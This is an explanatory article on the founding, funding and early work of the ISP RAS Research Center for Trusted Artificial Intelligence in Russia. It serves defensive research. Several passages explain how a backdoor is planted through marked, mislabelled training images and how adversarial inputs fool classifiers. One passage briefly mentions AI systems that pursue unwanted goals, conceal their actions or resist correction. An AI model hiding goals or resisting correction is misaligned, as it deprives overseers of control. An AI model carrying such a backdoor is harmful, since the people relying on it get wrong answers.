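# The ISP RAS Research Center for Trusted Artificial Intelligence and the 2021 Russian grant competition that founded it

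## Why Russia set out to fund AI research centres, 2019 to July 2021

The ISP RAS Research Center for Trusted Artificial Intelligence is a Moscow research centre that develops methods and software for protecting AI systems against errors, tampering and attack. The Ivannikov Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences (ISP RAS) founded the centre in 2021 with a grant won in a government competition. ISP RAS was one of six winners, according to ICT.Moscow's *Six AI Research Centers in Russia Chosen for Grants of $14 Million* (2021). The government had been working towards such a scheme since 2019, by which time ISP RAS had long been working on the security of ordinary software.

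### ISP RAS before 2021

ISP RAS was formed on 25 January 1994 from two departments of the Academy's Institute for Cybernetics Problems, one for system programming and one for numerical software. System programming means writing the software that other software depends on, such as operating systems and compilers. The institute has more than 200 researchers and engineers, according to OSADL, an open-source industry association to which it belongs. According to ISP RAS, the academician V. P. Ivannikov headed it for 21 years, and Arutyun Avetisyan has been director since 2015.

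The institute has researched static analysis since 2002. A static analyser reads a program's code without running it and looks for likely mistakes, such as places where the program could write more data into a block of memory than it can hold or divide by a number that might be zero. ISP RAS's *Svace Static Analyzer* lists more than 50 classes of defect that Svace, the institute's own analyser, can find. Samsung began joint projects with the institute in 2009 to bring Svace into its software development. From 2015 Samsung used no other code analyser, as East-West Digital News reported in *Russian research institute provides Samsung with code analysis tool*. This is decent evidence that Svace works on large commercial programs. The developers told the newspaper Vedomosti that a programmer makes nearly 20 mistakes in a thousand lines and that Svace cuts that number several-fold, but this is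 weaker evidence because the estimate is their own.

Fuzzing, or fuzz testing, tackles the same problem by running the program. The tester feeds it a huge number of random or deliberately malformed inputs and watches for crashes. Each crash comes with an input that reproduces it, whereas a static analyser can raise false alarms, but fuzzing reaches only the parts of a program that its inputs happen to exercise. Fuzzing is a form of dynamic analysis, the study of a program while it runs. ISP RAS also has a dynamic analysis tool, ISP Crusher. The institute makes a "safe compiler" too, which turns source code into an executable program without introducing new vulnerabilities.

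These tools work best as part of a secure development lifecycle, a routine that includes security work at every stage of making a program. Avetisyan (2024), *Trusted Artificial Intelligence*, describes the version that Microsoft published in 2004. Programmers take security training, set security requirements, and model possible attacks while they design the program. They avoid unsafe functions and run static analysis as they write the code, then use fuzzing in the testing stage. Before release, the team does a final security review and plans its response to later incidents. Russia adopted a national standard for secure development in 2016. Avetisyan uses the Heartbleed flaw, a memory error in a widely used encryption library, to show why antivirus software and access checks are not enough. The faulty version came out in March 2012, and nobody found the error for two years, by which time it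 exposed half a million websites to the theft of logins and passwords.

Machine learning fits this routine only partly. Machine-learning frameworks, the software libraries developers use to build and run models, are ordinary code that existing tools can analyse, although they are large (more than 7 million lines in PyTorch and more than 10 million in TensorFlow). But a trained model stores what it has learned in its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and tools that analyse code reveal little about those. An attacker can slip poisoned examples into the training data, or hide a backdoor in a ready-made model that other people download and reuse.

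At ISP RAS, "trusted" AI (*doverennyi* in Russian) chiefly means AI that is secure against errors, tampering and attack, a narrower sense than some others give the term. Avetisyan says the institute set up a centre for it in 2021 because of the gap between code and models. He was writing three years later as director of the host institute, so his account is good evidence of how ISP RAS understands the centre but weaker evidence of why the government paid for one. The policy documents of 2019 to 2021 are better sources for the government's reasons.

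### From the national strategy to the federal project

On 10 October 2019 Vladimir Putin signed Decree 490, *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation*, which approved a national AI strategy for the years up to 2030. In it, he also gave the government until 15 December 2019 to approve a federal project called "Artificial Intelligence". The project, a government spending programme, was to be part of the larger Digital Economy national programme.

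The first of the strategy's six objectives is to support research. One aim of basic research was "strong" AI, a system that can solve many kinds of problems and adapt to new conditions as a person does. The state expected a significant rise by 2024 in articles and citations in leading international journals, in registered inventions and software, and in applied solutions that people use.

The strategy contains no plan for research centres, though, and does not use the term "trusted AI". It does say that neural networks are extremely hard to interpret, that people may therefore doubt or reject the results, and that this low trust could hold the technology back. Its obligatory principles include transparency, security and technological sovereignty, which means relying mainly on Russian technology. A few passages come closer to the work of ISP RAS, such as a call for common standards of software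 security and fault tolerance. But the strategy attributes the lack of trust mostly to users being unable to see how a system reached its answer, while ISP RAS had been working on the problem of attackers who get in through a flaw.

The federal project's charter, which Russian officials call a "passport", is dated 27 August 2020, more than eight months after Putin's deadline. The project was to run from January 2021 to the end of 2024, according to the Government Commission on Digital Development's *Passport of the Federal Project "Artificial Intelligence"* (2020). Deputy prime minister Dmitry Chernyshenko oversaw the project, and a deputy minister of economic development headed it.

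The research centres appear in the passport as "result 2.1". The state was to create at least six of them in 2021 and support at least six in each year up to 2024. The entry also names fields that the centres should include: "strong" AI, trusted system software for AI, and the ethics of using AI. It does not name any host institutions, although the commission named recipients elsewhere in the passport. The Skolkovo Foundation, a state-backed innovation fund, was to support pilot projects, and the Academy of Cryptography was to research secure AI for state information systems.

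The phrase "trusted system software" nearly describes what ISP RAS does, but nothing in the wording ties it to the institute, and other Russian organisations also write system software.

In the passport, the commission planned on federal money alone for most of the project. The centres were one of only three items for which it also counted on money from outside the federal budget, along with Skolkovo's pilot projects and a series of hackathons. This suggests that officials wanted the centres to do research that companies would find useful enough to pay for in part.

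### The draft rules of January 2021 and their targets

Besides the passport, the government had to adopt a resolution for each subsidy, with rules on who would get it and on what terms, before any money could be paid. On 17 January 2021 the Russian Ministry of Economic Development reported on the country's open data portal that officials had posted drafts of seven such resolutions online for an independent anti-corruption review (*Draft Resolutions have been Prepared Concerning the Allocation of 16.5 Billion Rubles*, 2021). Six of the drafts dealt with pilot projects in industry; small companies and open-source developers; hackathons and lectures; a publicity campaign to raise public confidence in AI; student projects and retraining; and a "center for expertise" for the federal project. The remaining draft, number 6 on the list, dealt with research centres.

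Its title named "strong" AI, trusted AI systems and the ethical aspects of using AI. In August, the second item had been "trusted system software". That term covers the code a model runs on, while "trusted AI systems" can also include the model and its data, where Avetisyan would later locate the new threats. The report does not explain the change.

The draft also had a table of targets. It divided the totals in the passport equally among six centres:

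| Draft target for each centre | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers at top-class AI conferences | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Articles in first-quartile journals | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| AI frameworks developed and updated | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Courses, lectures and seminars (running total) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Postgraduate students on staff | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Industrial partners | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

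A first-quartile journal is one in the top quarter of its field by citations. Russian officials usually write the top class of conferences as A*, after an international ranking of computer science venues, but the draft has "A+" and the passport uses both. An industrial partner is a company that helps to set the research tasks and pays part of the cost. The draft targets for papers and articles are yearly, so a centre that met them exactly would have produced 15 of each by the end of 2024. A centre need not create a new framework every year, since the passport refers to creating frameworks and then supporting them.

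These are draft figures, which the government could still change before it adopted the rules. The final figures should be in the adopted resolution.

Fifteen conference papers in four years was a sizeable target by national standards. According to the passport, Russian specialists published 33 papers at A* conferences in 2019. The commission wanted 36 in 2021, 48 in 2022, 60 in 2023 and 90 in 2024. The six centres together were to contribute 6, 18, 30 and 36 in those years. If those papers count towards the national total, the rest of the country was expected to publish exactly 30 a year from 2021 to 2023, slightly fewer than in 2019. The planned growth would therefore have come entirely from the centres until 2024, when the rest of the country was expected to publish 54.

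The targets are also the same for every centre, so a centre for trusted AI would need as many papers, courses and students as a centre for "strong" AI. None of the targets measures whether AI systems have become more secure or easier to trust.

### Resolution 1120 and what the ministry wanted

The government set rules for other parts of the federal project before it set rules for research centres. It adopted Resolution 456, for small companies, on 27 March 2021 and Resolution 767, for Skolkovo's pilot projects, on 21 May. The Ministry of Economic Development's *On the Approval of Certain Methods for Calculating Indicators of the Federal Project "Artificial Intelligence"* (2021) cites both. Resolution 1120, for research centres, followed on 5 July.

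A later spending order, the Government of the Russian Federation's *Order No. 2715-r of 5 October 2023* (2023), quotes the resolution's title in full. The title lists the same three fields as the January draft: "strong" AI, trusted AI systems and the ethics of AI. Trusted AI was therefore a state priority before the competition had any winners, and in its earlier form, as trusted system software, it had been one since August 2020. ISP RAS had to persuade the government only that it was the right place for the work. The title does not define "trusted", which left whoever won some room to interpret it.

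The new element in the title was the recipient of the subsidy, the Analytical Center for the Government of the Russian Federation, a non-profit body that would pass the money on to the research centres as grants. Kamalova, in *Universities and organizations will receive grants to fund their AI research centers*, reported that the Ministry of Economic Development would form a special working group of AI experts and state officials to choose the winners. In the January drafts, the Analytical Center also housed the "center for expertise", whose job under the passport was to monitor the federal project. If the government adopted that draft unchanged, the Analytical Center both handed out the centres' grants and monitored the programme to which they belonged.

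According to Kamalova's summary of the rules, universities and other organisations could spend the grant, within a yearly limit, on the centre's staff, software, equipment and accessories, participation in international scientific conferences, and services the centre needed to function. Most of these are ordinary research expenses. The conference funding fits the draft targets, which would have required centres to publish papers at top conferences, among other things.

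At a press briefing in 2021, deputy minister Vladislav Fedulov told journalists that the federal project as a whole should produce not only research but also solutions that businesses would use immediately: "we don't want to get a pile of papers". Realnoe Vremya reported the remark in *Vyacheslav Fedulov*, whose headline gets his first name wrong. The rules for some parts of the project supported this aim. Skolkovo, for example, gave its grants to the company that was going to use an AI system, not to the developer. The rules for the research centres supported it less, at least in the draft. Two of the six targets count publications, and two more concern teaching and students. The framework is the only product on the list, and a centre could meet that target without a single company using the result. The industrial partner was therefore the main safeguard against centres producing only papers,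 because a company that pays for part of the work has a reason to ask for something it can use.

The competition opened on 15 July 2021, ten days after the resolution, according to Skoltech's *Russian government announces competitive selection of AI research centers* (2021). Less than half of the scheme's first year remained. Top conferences take months to review submissions, so if the draft targets for 2021 stayed in place, a winner would probably have had to meet them with work it began before receiving the grant.

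## The competition and its six winners, July to October 2021

### The call and its conditions

Applicants could bid in 14 areas of AI. Skoltech, a graduate university in Moscow which later won one of the grants, listed many of them when the call came out: medicine, urban infrastructure, agriculture and food production, environmental monitoring, robotics and industrial automation, services, biometrics, cybersecurity and the ethics of AI. The area closest to the work of ISP RAS was "AI system analysis and verification tools". Verifying a system means checking that it meets its specification. The term "trusted AI" appears in the title of Resolution 1120 but not in Skoltech's summary.

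The two terms probably refer to the same area. The *Research* page of Russia's national AI portal has a later list of research areas, also with 14 entries, that includes trusted AI. Several entries match the winners' topics almost word for word, such as "reducing the carbon footprint" and "cross-industry AI technologies", though the portal does not present the list as the competition's. *Cybersecurity in the Context of Artificial Intelligence* is also consistent with this. In it, Avetisyan (2022) wrote that the ISP RAS centre's programme was to produce platforms for developing and verifying AI technologies with a required level of trust.

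The Ministry of Economic Development wanted the centres to develop products. Its guideline for the competition defined a centre's end product as software, or hardware and software together, at a high level of technological maturity, or close to ready for use. Fedulov, the deputy minister, said the jury would pay particular attention to AI applications that could be available to businesses, public authorities and individuals in the short term. He listed better planning and forecasting, automated factory work, safer workers, robots and logistics as benefits, but not protecting AI from attack. ISP RAS had an advantage on maturity, however, because Samsung already used its code analyser.

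Every applicant also needed an industrial partner. According to Skoltech, the partner would decide the centre's focus and fund the relevant research. ITMO.NEWS, the news site of ITMO University in St Petersburg, called the partner the key condition for applying. Some companies committed money before they knew the result. Sber, Russia's largest bank, for example, signed a co-financing agreement with Skoltech so that the two could compete for the grant together.

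The partner rule excluded any subject that no company would pay for, before experts had read the bids. This may have disadvantaged bids on the ethics of AI, one of the three fields in the title of Resolution 1120. ITMO and ISP RAS won with the other two fields, strong AI and trusted AI respectively, but none of the six winners made ethics its main topic. Without a list of the applicants, it is impossible to say whether anyone submitted a bid on ethics.

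### From 36 applicants to six

Thirty-six organisations applied. An expert council reviewed the bids and a separate working group voted on them. HSE University, another of the winners, reported in *HSE University Receives Government Grant to Create AI Research Centre* (2021) that the Analytical Center formed the council on Chernyshenko's instructions. Grigory Andrushchak, who headed the Analytical Center's project office for research centres, said in July that the council consisted of dozens of leading AI professionals, who had also identified the priority areas for support.

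Chernyshenko chaired the working group, which had 16 experts. ITMO.NEWS reported that the six winners came from a shortlist of nine, but did not say who drew it up. Whoever did had more influence on the outcome than the voters, since 27 of the 30 unsuccessful applicants were eliminated at that stage.

The vote took place on or shortly before 5 October 2021, when ICT.Moscow published the result at 15:44 Moscow time. HSE University's announcement quotes Chernyshenko as saying "Today, we selected applications" but does not date the remark, and neither Skoltech nor ITMO gives a date for the meeting. The organisers therefore took at most 82 days to collect and review the applications, draw up a shortlist and vote.

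These accounts contain no scores, and no criteria beyond the general preferences in the call. They also omit the names of the 16 experts, the three losing finalists and the other 27 losers. Without this information, it is hard to judge how fair the selection was. Russia's AI research community is small. Skoltech's president, Alexander Kuleshov, put his own university's share of the country's A* papers on AI at nearly 40 per cent. Some of the experts could well have had ties to an applicant, but the accounts don't show whether any did, or what rules applied to experts who did.

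It is also unclear whether ISP RAS had a rival on trusted AI. According to ICT.Moscow, the most popular areas among the applicants were cross-industry AI and AI for various sectors of the economy, the optimisation of management decisions, medicine, and manufacturing. Trusted AI is not on that list, which suggests that ISP RAS had fewer direct competitors than HSE University, whose topic was cross-industry AI. How much this helped depends on how the experts voted. If they wanted one good centre in each of several fields, ISP RAS had to beat only the other bids on trusted AI, if there were any. If they took the six best bids regardless of field, it had to beat applicants from every field. The six winners all had different main topics, which fits the first method better but does not rule out the second.

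### What the grants were worth

The adopted rules capped each organisation's grant at 150.4 million rubles in 2021 and 250.6 million in each later year, according to Kamalova. The other totals that officials announced mostly follow from these two numbers. The table compares them with the amounts in the Russian Ministry of Economic Development's January draft.

| Million rubles | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Total |
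|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling for one centre | 150.4 | 250.6 | 250.6 | 250.6 | 902.2 |
| Ceiling for six centres | 902.4 | 1,503.6 | 1,503.6 | 1,503.6 | 5,413.2 |
| January draft, whole scheme | 1,200 | 2,000 | 2,000 | no figure | 5,200 |

A centre could therefore receive 902.2 million rubles by the end of 2024, or about $12.5 million at the exchange rate that ICT.Moscow used. Chernyshenko rounded this to "up to 1 billion". Six such grants total 5.41 billion rubles, which matches the 5.4 billion in the call and on the national AI portal's *Ecosystem* page. The six ceilings for 2021 together also match the 900 million that Realnoe Vremya reported for the first year. All these figures are upper limits, and the winners' announcements do not give the amount each host received.

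The draft's 5.2 billion covers only three years, so it can't be compared directly with the final 5.4 billion. Russia's federal budget sets spending for one year and plans it for the next two, so the 2021 budget ended with 2023 and officials had no 2024 figure to put in the draft. Kamalova's figure of 4.1 billion for the cost of the adopted scheme also covers only 2021 to 2023. Six ceilings for those years add up to 3.91 billion, and she does not explain the remaining 190 million.

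The scheme's funding for the same three years fell by about a fifth between January and July, from 5.2 billion to 4.1 billion rubles. If six centres had shared the January money equally, each would have had 200 million rubles in 2021 and 333 million in each of the next two years. The adopted ceilings are 75 per cent of those amounts in every year, which looks like a uniform cut of a quarter for each centre, slightly deeper than the overall cut.

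A centre that won in early October also had less than three months left in 2021 to spend its first-year money. To use the full 150.4 million, it would have had to spend at more than twice the monthly rate of the later years. HSE University scheduled its centre's first key events for 1 November.

Chernyshenko put total funding at 7 billion rubles, including extra-budgetary funding. If the federal grants came to 5.41 billion, partners and other outside sources were to supply about 1.59 billion, which is 23 per cent of the total, or an average of 265 million for each centre over the four years. Realnoe Vremya reported the outside share as a third of the 7 billion, which would leave only about 4.7 billion for the grants. The 23 per cent figure is more likely to be right because it agrees with the ceilings and with the amount in the call.

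By mid-2023, with about a year and a half still to run, the centres had attracted 2.5 billion rubles of private investment, according to ITMO.NEWS, over 50% more than the planned 1.59 billion. The figure covers all six centres, so it does not show how much ISP RAS raised. "Private" is also a loose description, because money from outside the federal budget could still come from state-controlled companies. Sber and the oil producer Gazprom Neft were both partners of winning centres. Sber is majority state-owned, as is Gazprom Neft's parent company, Gazprom.

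### The other five winners

Skoltech proposed to use AI to help managers cut their organisations' carbon footprints. *Skoltech to create AI research center for carbon footprint reduction* (Skoltech, 2021) named Evgeny Burnaev as the centre's head and described three possible products. One would combine satellite data with ground measurements from test sites to track how much greenhouse gas an area emits and absorbs. Another would help companies manage environmental and social risks. A third would model an underground reservoir to find the best way to inject carbon dioxide for storage. The researchers also planned more basic work on "physics-informed" AI, which combines machine learning with equations that describe a physical process, and on ways to train and compress neural networks with less energy. Sber was the industrial partner. Managers at Gazprom Neft, the technology company Yandex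 and CityAir, which had worked with Skoltech on high-resolution weather forecasts, welcomed the award.

HSE University, also in Moscow, had the broadest topic, which was cross-industry AI technologies and AI for "other priority sectors". Departments on its campuses in Moscow, St Petersburg, Nizhny Novgorod and Perm joined the programme, including law, philosophy and economics. Its three partners brought specific problems. Sber was interested in risk analysis, including psychological profiles of future borrowers, and in automating routine operations. Yandex wanted better pricing models for crowdsourcing, where one group of users pays another to do small tasks, and new ways to estimate the uncertainty of driverless cars' algorithms. The AI centre of the telecoms company MTS wanted to improve sound quality and to train neural networks on small amounts of data. Alexey Masyutin was head of the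 HSE centre by November 2023.

Dmitry Vetrov, a professor at HSE, said that its computer science faculty would present ten papers in December 2021 at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences. The conference had accepted these papers before HSE's centre started work, and the draft target was 15 papers in four years. A university like HSE could have met that target easily, at least if papers from before the grant counted.

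ITMO's centre, "Strong AI in Industry", took its name from the most ambitious goal of the national strategy, but ITMO used "strong AI" more modestly, to mean a system that could match the creative work of a professional such as a designer, an engineer or a manager. The first large project, with Gazprom Neft, was a system to help plan the development of oil and gas deposits, including where to build each facility, in what order, and with what resources. Other joint projects were to cover the design of Arctic facilities and the organisation of business processes. The Russian branches of Siemens and Huawei were also partners. Alexander Boukhanovsky, whom ITMO.NEWS later named as the centre's head, said that ITMO planned open licences for its projects because of the grant's conditions and an agreement with the partners. Others would be able to use the software, which Gazprom Neft was helping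 to fund, free of charge.

Innopolis University, in Tatarstan, won with a centre for AI in the digital transformation of the economy. The best description of its work is *Innopolis University, ITMO and HSE Presented the Results of AI Research*, published two years later by the non-profit organisation Digital Economy (2023). By then Innopolis had a software platform for analysing data and supporting decisions, with a common core and separate frameworks for new materials, industry and medicine. It had used the platform to predict the properties of materials, monitor energy facilities with drones and cameras, speed up warehouse operations, inspect vehicles and analyse medical images. The centre mainly aimed to make Russian platforms that could be exported. Neither Digital Economy nor the October 2021 accounts from HSE, ITMO and Skoltech name an industrial partner for Innopolis, although the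 university must have had one to apply.

The Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology (MIPT) chose applied AI systems. Its main subject was natural language analysis, for uses such as conversational assistants in online shopping, and its secondary subject was AI for robots and driverless vehicles. *Prospects for Applying Artificial Intelligence to Applied Business Problems* (Kondratyev, Pivovarov, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2022) describes Sber as the partner. The bank and the institute had worked together from 2017 to 2020 on iPavlov, a project whose technology the new centre planned to reuse. Kondratyev and colleagues date the centre's creation to 2022, but their article, submitted in October of that year, already describes a year of active work. MIPT therefore probably started soon after the award and completed the formalities later.

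### ISP RAS and its partners

Sber backed three of these five centres and Gazprom Neft was the lead partner of a fourth, but neither was a partner in ISP RAS's centre. In an article he submitted in April 2022, Avetisyan listed EC-Leasing, Interprocom, TechnoProm and the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky Lab among the centre's partners. He was writing six months after the award, so the list may differ from the one in the bid. It does not include Samsung, although Avetisyan mentions a long-term contract with the company for research on making machine-learning models easier to interpret.

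According to Avetisyan, the industrial partners prepared and handed over datasets, tested trusted versions of machine-learning frameworks, and tried out the results in operation. He does not mention them choosing research topics or paying for the work, the two roles Skoltech described in the call. The rules required funding from a partner, so ISP RAS must have had some, but Avetisyan gives no amount. His list is better evidence that companies were willing to try the centre's tools than that they wanted them enough to pay.

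The centre also had academic partners, including three fellow winners (MIPT, Skoltech and Innopolis), Moscow State University, the Lobachevsky University in Nizhny Novgorod and the Academy's Institute of Psychology. It makes sense that ISP RAS would work with its former competitors, because they mostly set out to build AI systems for particular uses, such as planning an oil field or answering a customer, while it made tools and methods for checking and protecting AI systems, whoever had built them. Testing such tools requires realistic models and data, which the other centres had. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence: Challenges and Promising Solutions* (Turdakov, Avetisyan, Arkhipenko and colleagues, 2022) describes the ISP RAS centre's task as creating a scientific and technological base for trust in AI technologies.

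There was some overlap with ISP RAS's work. HSE University's *AI Research Centre* lists uncertainty estimation among its basic research topics, and a driverless car is easier to trust if it flags uncertain predictions. But this work mainly helps with mistakes that a model makes by itself, whereas ISP RAS also had to deal with people who try to cause mistakes.

This difference made the value of the ISP RAS centre harder to demonstrate under rules that favoured quick, practical results. An oil company can compare the cost of a field with and without a planning system, but a company that buys protection against poisoned training data may never find out whether anyone would have attacked it.

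## The centre's mandate and its first year, October 2021 to the end of 2022

The grant agreement with ISP RAS dates from 2 November 2021, four weeks after the vote. The centre's mandate starts from problems that the institute's existing code-checking tools could not solve.

### Why clean code is not enough

A neural network's code mostly tells the computer to multiply and add long lists of numbers. The same code can run a model that reads road signs and one that recognises faces, with only the parameters changed. Avetisyan therefore argued in his 2024 article that the methods used to check ordinary software cannot fully check a model. A static analyser could find no fault in the program even if the model contained a backdoor.

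To plant a backdoor, an attacker can add a small mark to a few training images and give those images a false label. The model learns to connect the mark with the label. It still classifies ordinary images well and makes errors only when the mark is present, so testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor unless the tester happens to use the mark.

Other attacks need no access to the training data. Avetisyan reproduces a well-known example in which a classifier labels a picture "panda" with 57.7 per cent confidence. After a change too small for a person to see, the classifier labels it "gibbon" with 99.3 per cent confidence. An input altered to cause such a mistake is called an adversarial input, and it works even if the code has no bugs. Keeping the model secret is not a reliable defence, because an adversarial input made for one model may also work on another.

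In *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a talk with the same title as the article, Avetisyan also raised the problem of how to certify a model that keeps changing. A model starts to go out of date as soon as its developers finish it, so they have to retrain it from time to time. Russian state standards, however, assume that a product never goes back from operation to development. A check of a model also covers only one set of parameters, which retraining replaces. Avetisyan left the problem open.

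Code checks still matter because an attacker who can exploit a bug in a machine-learning framework doesn't need to fool the model. Avetisyan noted in the same talk that the model is the central part of an AI system but not the largest. The mandate therefore covers both the code and the model. The centre was also meant to teach new courses, build a community of researchers across institutions and give all users equal access to its results. It coordinated its research with the Academy of Cryptography and reported interim results to the Federal Service for Technical and Export Control (FSTEC), the state body that certifies security products.

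### Three meanings of "trusted"

Russia already had a state standard on trust in AI, GOST R 59276-2020. It defines trust as the confidence of users, and of regulators where necessary, that a system can do its assigned tasks with the required quality. This definition is broad, since quality can include accuracy and reliability as well as security. It also depends on what people believe, so a bad system could count as trusted if its users were badly informed. Garbuk (2020), in *The features of using the concept of "trust" in the area of artificial intelligence*, warned that the word's history in the human sciences limits how far it can apply to AI, and that ignoring those limits could be dangerous.

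The Presidium of the Russian Academy of Sciences, the Academy's governing body, gave the term a different meaning on 23 November 2021. After hearing reports on AI security from the academicians Avetisyan and I. A. Sokolov, it warned in its resolution, *Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Information Security* (2021), that uncontrolled development of AI could threaten humanity. It linked this danger to the terms "friendly" and "trustworthy" AI, which it explained as AI that is benevolent towards people.

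Avetisyan uses "trusted" for AI technologies that are protected and secure. In his 2023 talk he based the idea of trust in software on the 2016 standard for secure development and a 2018 order from FSTEC, both of which predate the AI standard. A system can be trusted in his sense but not in the Presidium's, or the reverse. For example, a chatbot built to defraud pensioners could resist every known attack and so be secure without being benevolent, while a well-meant medical system could be easy to tamper with.

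The Presidium's practical decisions were closer to Avetisyan's meaning and to the state standard than to its own. It gave one of the Academy's scientific councils until 1 June 2022 to develop a method for assessing trust in AI. It also told one of the Academy's departments to draft several proposals by 1 March 2022:

- The science ministry would set up at least five new laboratories.
- The Ministry of Economic Development would create at least three more research centres, at regional institutions.
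- The Russian Science Foundation would support at least ten projects a year by small groups.
- The national standards agency would draft a standard for assessing trust in AI systems.

The Presidium knew that one of the six new centres was already working on trusted AI, so it evidently thought one was too few. The request for an assessment method also shows how early the work was. When the government funded a centre to make AI trustworthy, Russian scientists did not yet have an agreed way to measure whether a system was trustworthy.

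### What the mandate leaves out

A technical report from the international standards body ISO (2020) gives a wider list of what trustworthiness in AI involves, including transparency, explainability, controllability, availability, resilience, reliability, accuracy, safety, security and privacy. The ISP RAS centre's work clearly covers security, resilience against attack and explainability. Avetisyan's 2023 talk also dealt with biased models, the theft of confidential data from trained models, and data drift, where the data a model receives in use no longer resemble its training data.

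The programme's main omission is controllability. It includes no work on systems that pursue goals their users don't want, conceal what they are doing or resist correction, and none on owners who deliberately use a secure system to do harm. Some of the centre's methods could help with control, although the centre did not set out to do this. For example, a tool that explains a model's decisions might expose an unwanted goal as well as a backdoor.

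Avetisyan's view of AI helps to explain the omission. In his article from early 2024, he described AI as a complex technology without agency. He wrote that human-level, or "strong", AI existed only in theory because nobody had the methods to build it, and he expected it only in the very distant future. Someone with this view would naturally worry more about attackers and careless developers than about losing control of an AI system.

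Some of his own examples of AI going wrong involved no attacker, though. One is a recruitment model at Amazon that favoured men because most of the CVs in its training data came from men. Another is a driverless Cruise car that hit a pedestrian in 2023 and dragged the victim six metres. Work on bias and on detecting a model's mistakes would address such cases, but protection against tampering would not.

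### Trusted versions of PyTorch and TensorFlow

Turdakov and colleagues described the programme and its first results in an article submitted in October 2022. They divided the work into trusted machine-learning frameworks, tools against threats specific to AI, methods for testing whether systems are trustworthy, and a cloud platform to bring the tools together. The tools were to counter adversarial inputs, backdoors and malicious code hidden in models, and to make models easier to interpret. They presented the work as the technical side of standard-setting, because a standard has little effect if developers lack the tools to meet it.

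Work on the frameworks produced the most concrete results. The researchers first looked for the parts of PyTorch and TensorFlow that an attacker could reach. They concentrated on the component that loads models, since developers often use ready-made models from untrusted sources. They also repaired TensorFlow's fuzzing tests in OSS-Fuzz, a project that continuously fuzzes open-source software.

| Errors found by October 2022 | PyTorch | TensorFlow |
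|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, with the institute's Sydr tool | 7 | 1 |
| Static analysis, with Svace | 13 | 8 |
| Total | 20 | 9 |

The researchers reported the errors to the frameworks' developers and proposed fixes for some of them. They then put the fixes into their own trusted versions, based on PyTorch 1.11.0 and TensorFlow 2.8.2, and gave these to industrial partners for trial use. According to Avetisyan's 2023 talk, one result of 2022 was the use of a trusted framework in version 3.0 of Kaspersky Machine Learning for Anomaly Detection, a commercial product.

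This is good evidence that the centre did useful work. Turdakov and colleagues link to proposed changes in the frameworks' public code, where outside programmers can inspect them. It is harder to judge how much safer the frameworks became, because the article does not give the severity of the errors. One of the TensorFlow errors was an endless loop, which can make a program hang but does not by itself let anyone steal data. PyTorch and TensorFlow change constantly, so the centre built a system to repeat the checks on new code and keep its trusted versions up to date.

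### Attacks on models and the CC-Cert bound

Researchers at the centre also showed that adversarial attacks work on realistic systems. Using models and data from Innopolis University and Lobachevsky University, they attacked models that predict a person's age from gene activity and a system that marks out regions of X-ray images. These were "white-box" attacks, in which the attacker knows the model's internal workings. Attacking without that knowledge would be harder.

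*CC-Cert* (Pautov, Tursynbek, Munkhoeva and colleagues, 2021) gives the clearest theoretical result on defence. For each image, it puts an upper bound on the probability that a model will fail when the image is changed at random, for example by rotating it or making it brighter. The aim was to guarantee that such failures would be rare.

An image classifier gives each possible class a score and chooses the highest. Let $Z$ be the largest change in any score after a random transformation of the image, and let $d$ be half the gap between the two highest scores. The classifier's answer can change only if $Z$ is at least $d$. The Chernoff–Cramér bound, a standard result in probability, limits how often this happens:

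$$P(Z \ge d) \le \frac{E[e^{tZ}]}{e^{td}} \quad \text{for every } t > 0.$$

The bound holds because $e^{tZ}$ is always positive and is at least $e^{td}$ whenever $Z$ reaches $d$. If $Z$ reached $d$ often, the average of $e^{tZ}$ would be large. The researchers estimate that average by randomly transforming the image many times, and choose $t$ to make the bound as low as possible.

CC-Cert needs fewer transformed copies of each image than the simpler method of counting how often the answer changes, because it uses the size of every change in the scores, including changes too small to alter the answer. Counting requires at least 10,000 copies of each image to show that the failure rate is below one in 10,000.

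Pautov and colleagues tested the method, which measures a model's robustness but does not improve it, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One model, trained to be less sensitive to changes in brightness, classified 88.67 per cent of unaltered images correctly. Under random brightness changes of up to 40 per cent in either direction, they could certify for 59.4 per cent of the images tested that the model was right and that its probability of failure was below one in ten million. With changes to both brightness and contrast, the certified share fell to zero.

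CC-Cert's main limitation is that attackers don't choose transformations at random. A failure rate of one in ten million still leaves some harmful transformations, and an attacker who knows the model can search for one. Pautov and colleagues say they left analysis of the worst case for later work. CC-Cert is therefore better suited to accidents, such as a tilted camera or poor light, than to the deliberate attacks central to ISP RAS's idea of trust. Turdakov and colleagues nevertheless list it among the centre's defences against adversarial attacks.

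Some of the other theory is further from practical security. In *The Power of First-Order Smooth Optimization for Black-Box Non-Smooth Problems*, Gasnikov, Novitskii and colleagues (2022) studied how to find the lowest value of a function when an algorithm can only obtain its value at chosen points. These values may contain small errors, which Turdakov and colleagues treat as a model of an attack. The method averages the function over small random shifts, which smooths its corners and allows the use of faster algorithms. Gasnikov and colleagues tested it on reinforcement learning and two standard statistical problems, but not on a system under attack.

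*The First Optimal Algorithm for Smooth and Strongly-Convex-Strongly-Concave Minimax Optimization* (Kovalev and Gasnikov, 2022) concerns problems in which one side tries to lower a value and the other tries to raise it. Turdakov and colleagues use such problems as a mathematical model of a defender and an attacker.

### Interpretability, benchmarks and the cloud platform

The work on interpretability began with a test bench that displays how a simple network divides points on a plane into two classes. Researchers proposed explaining a decision by showing the training examples that the model treats as most similar. They also suggested building a decision tree that imitates the network. A statistical check of each branch could then show where the network's answers deserve little confidence.

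Other researchers in the programme developed two ways to spot likely mistakes by Transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. Both need little computing power. One compares the answers of several versions of the model, each with different parameters in the last layer switched off. The other measures the distance between the model's representation of an input and that of the nearest training example. In experiments on classifying texts and picking out names, these methods detected errors more reliably than some that need more computing power.

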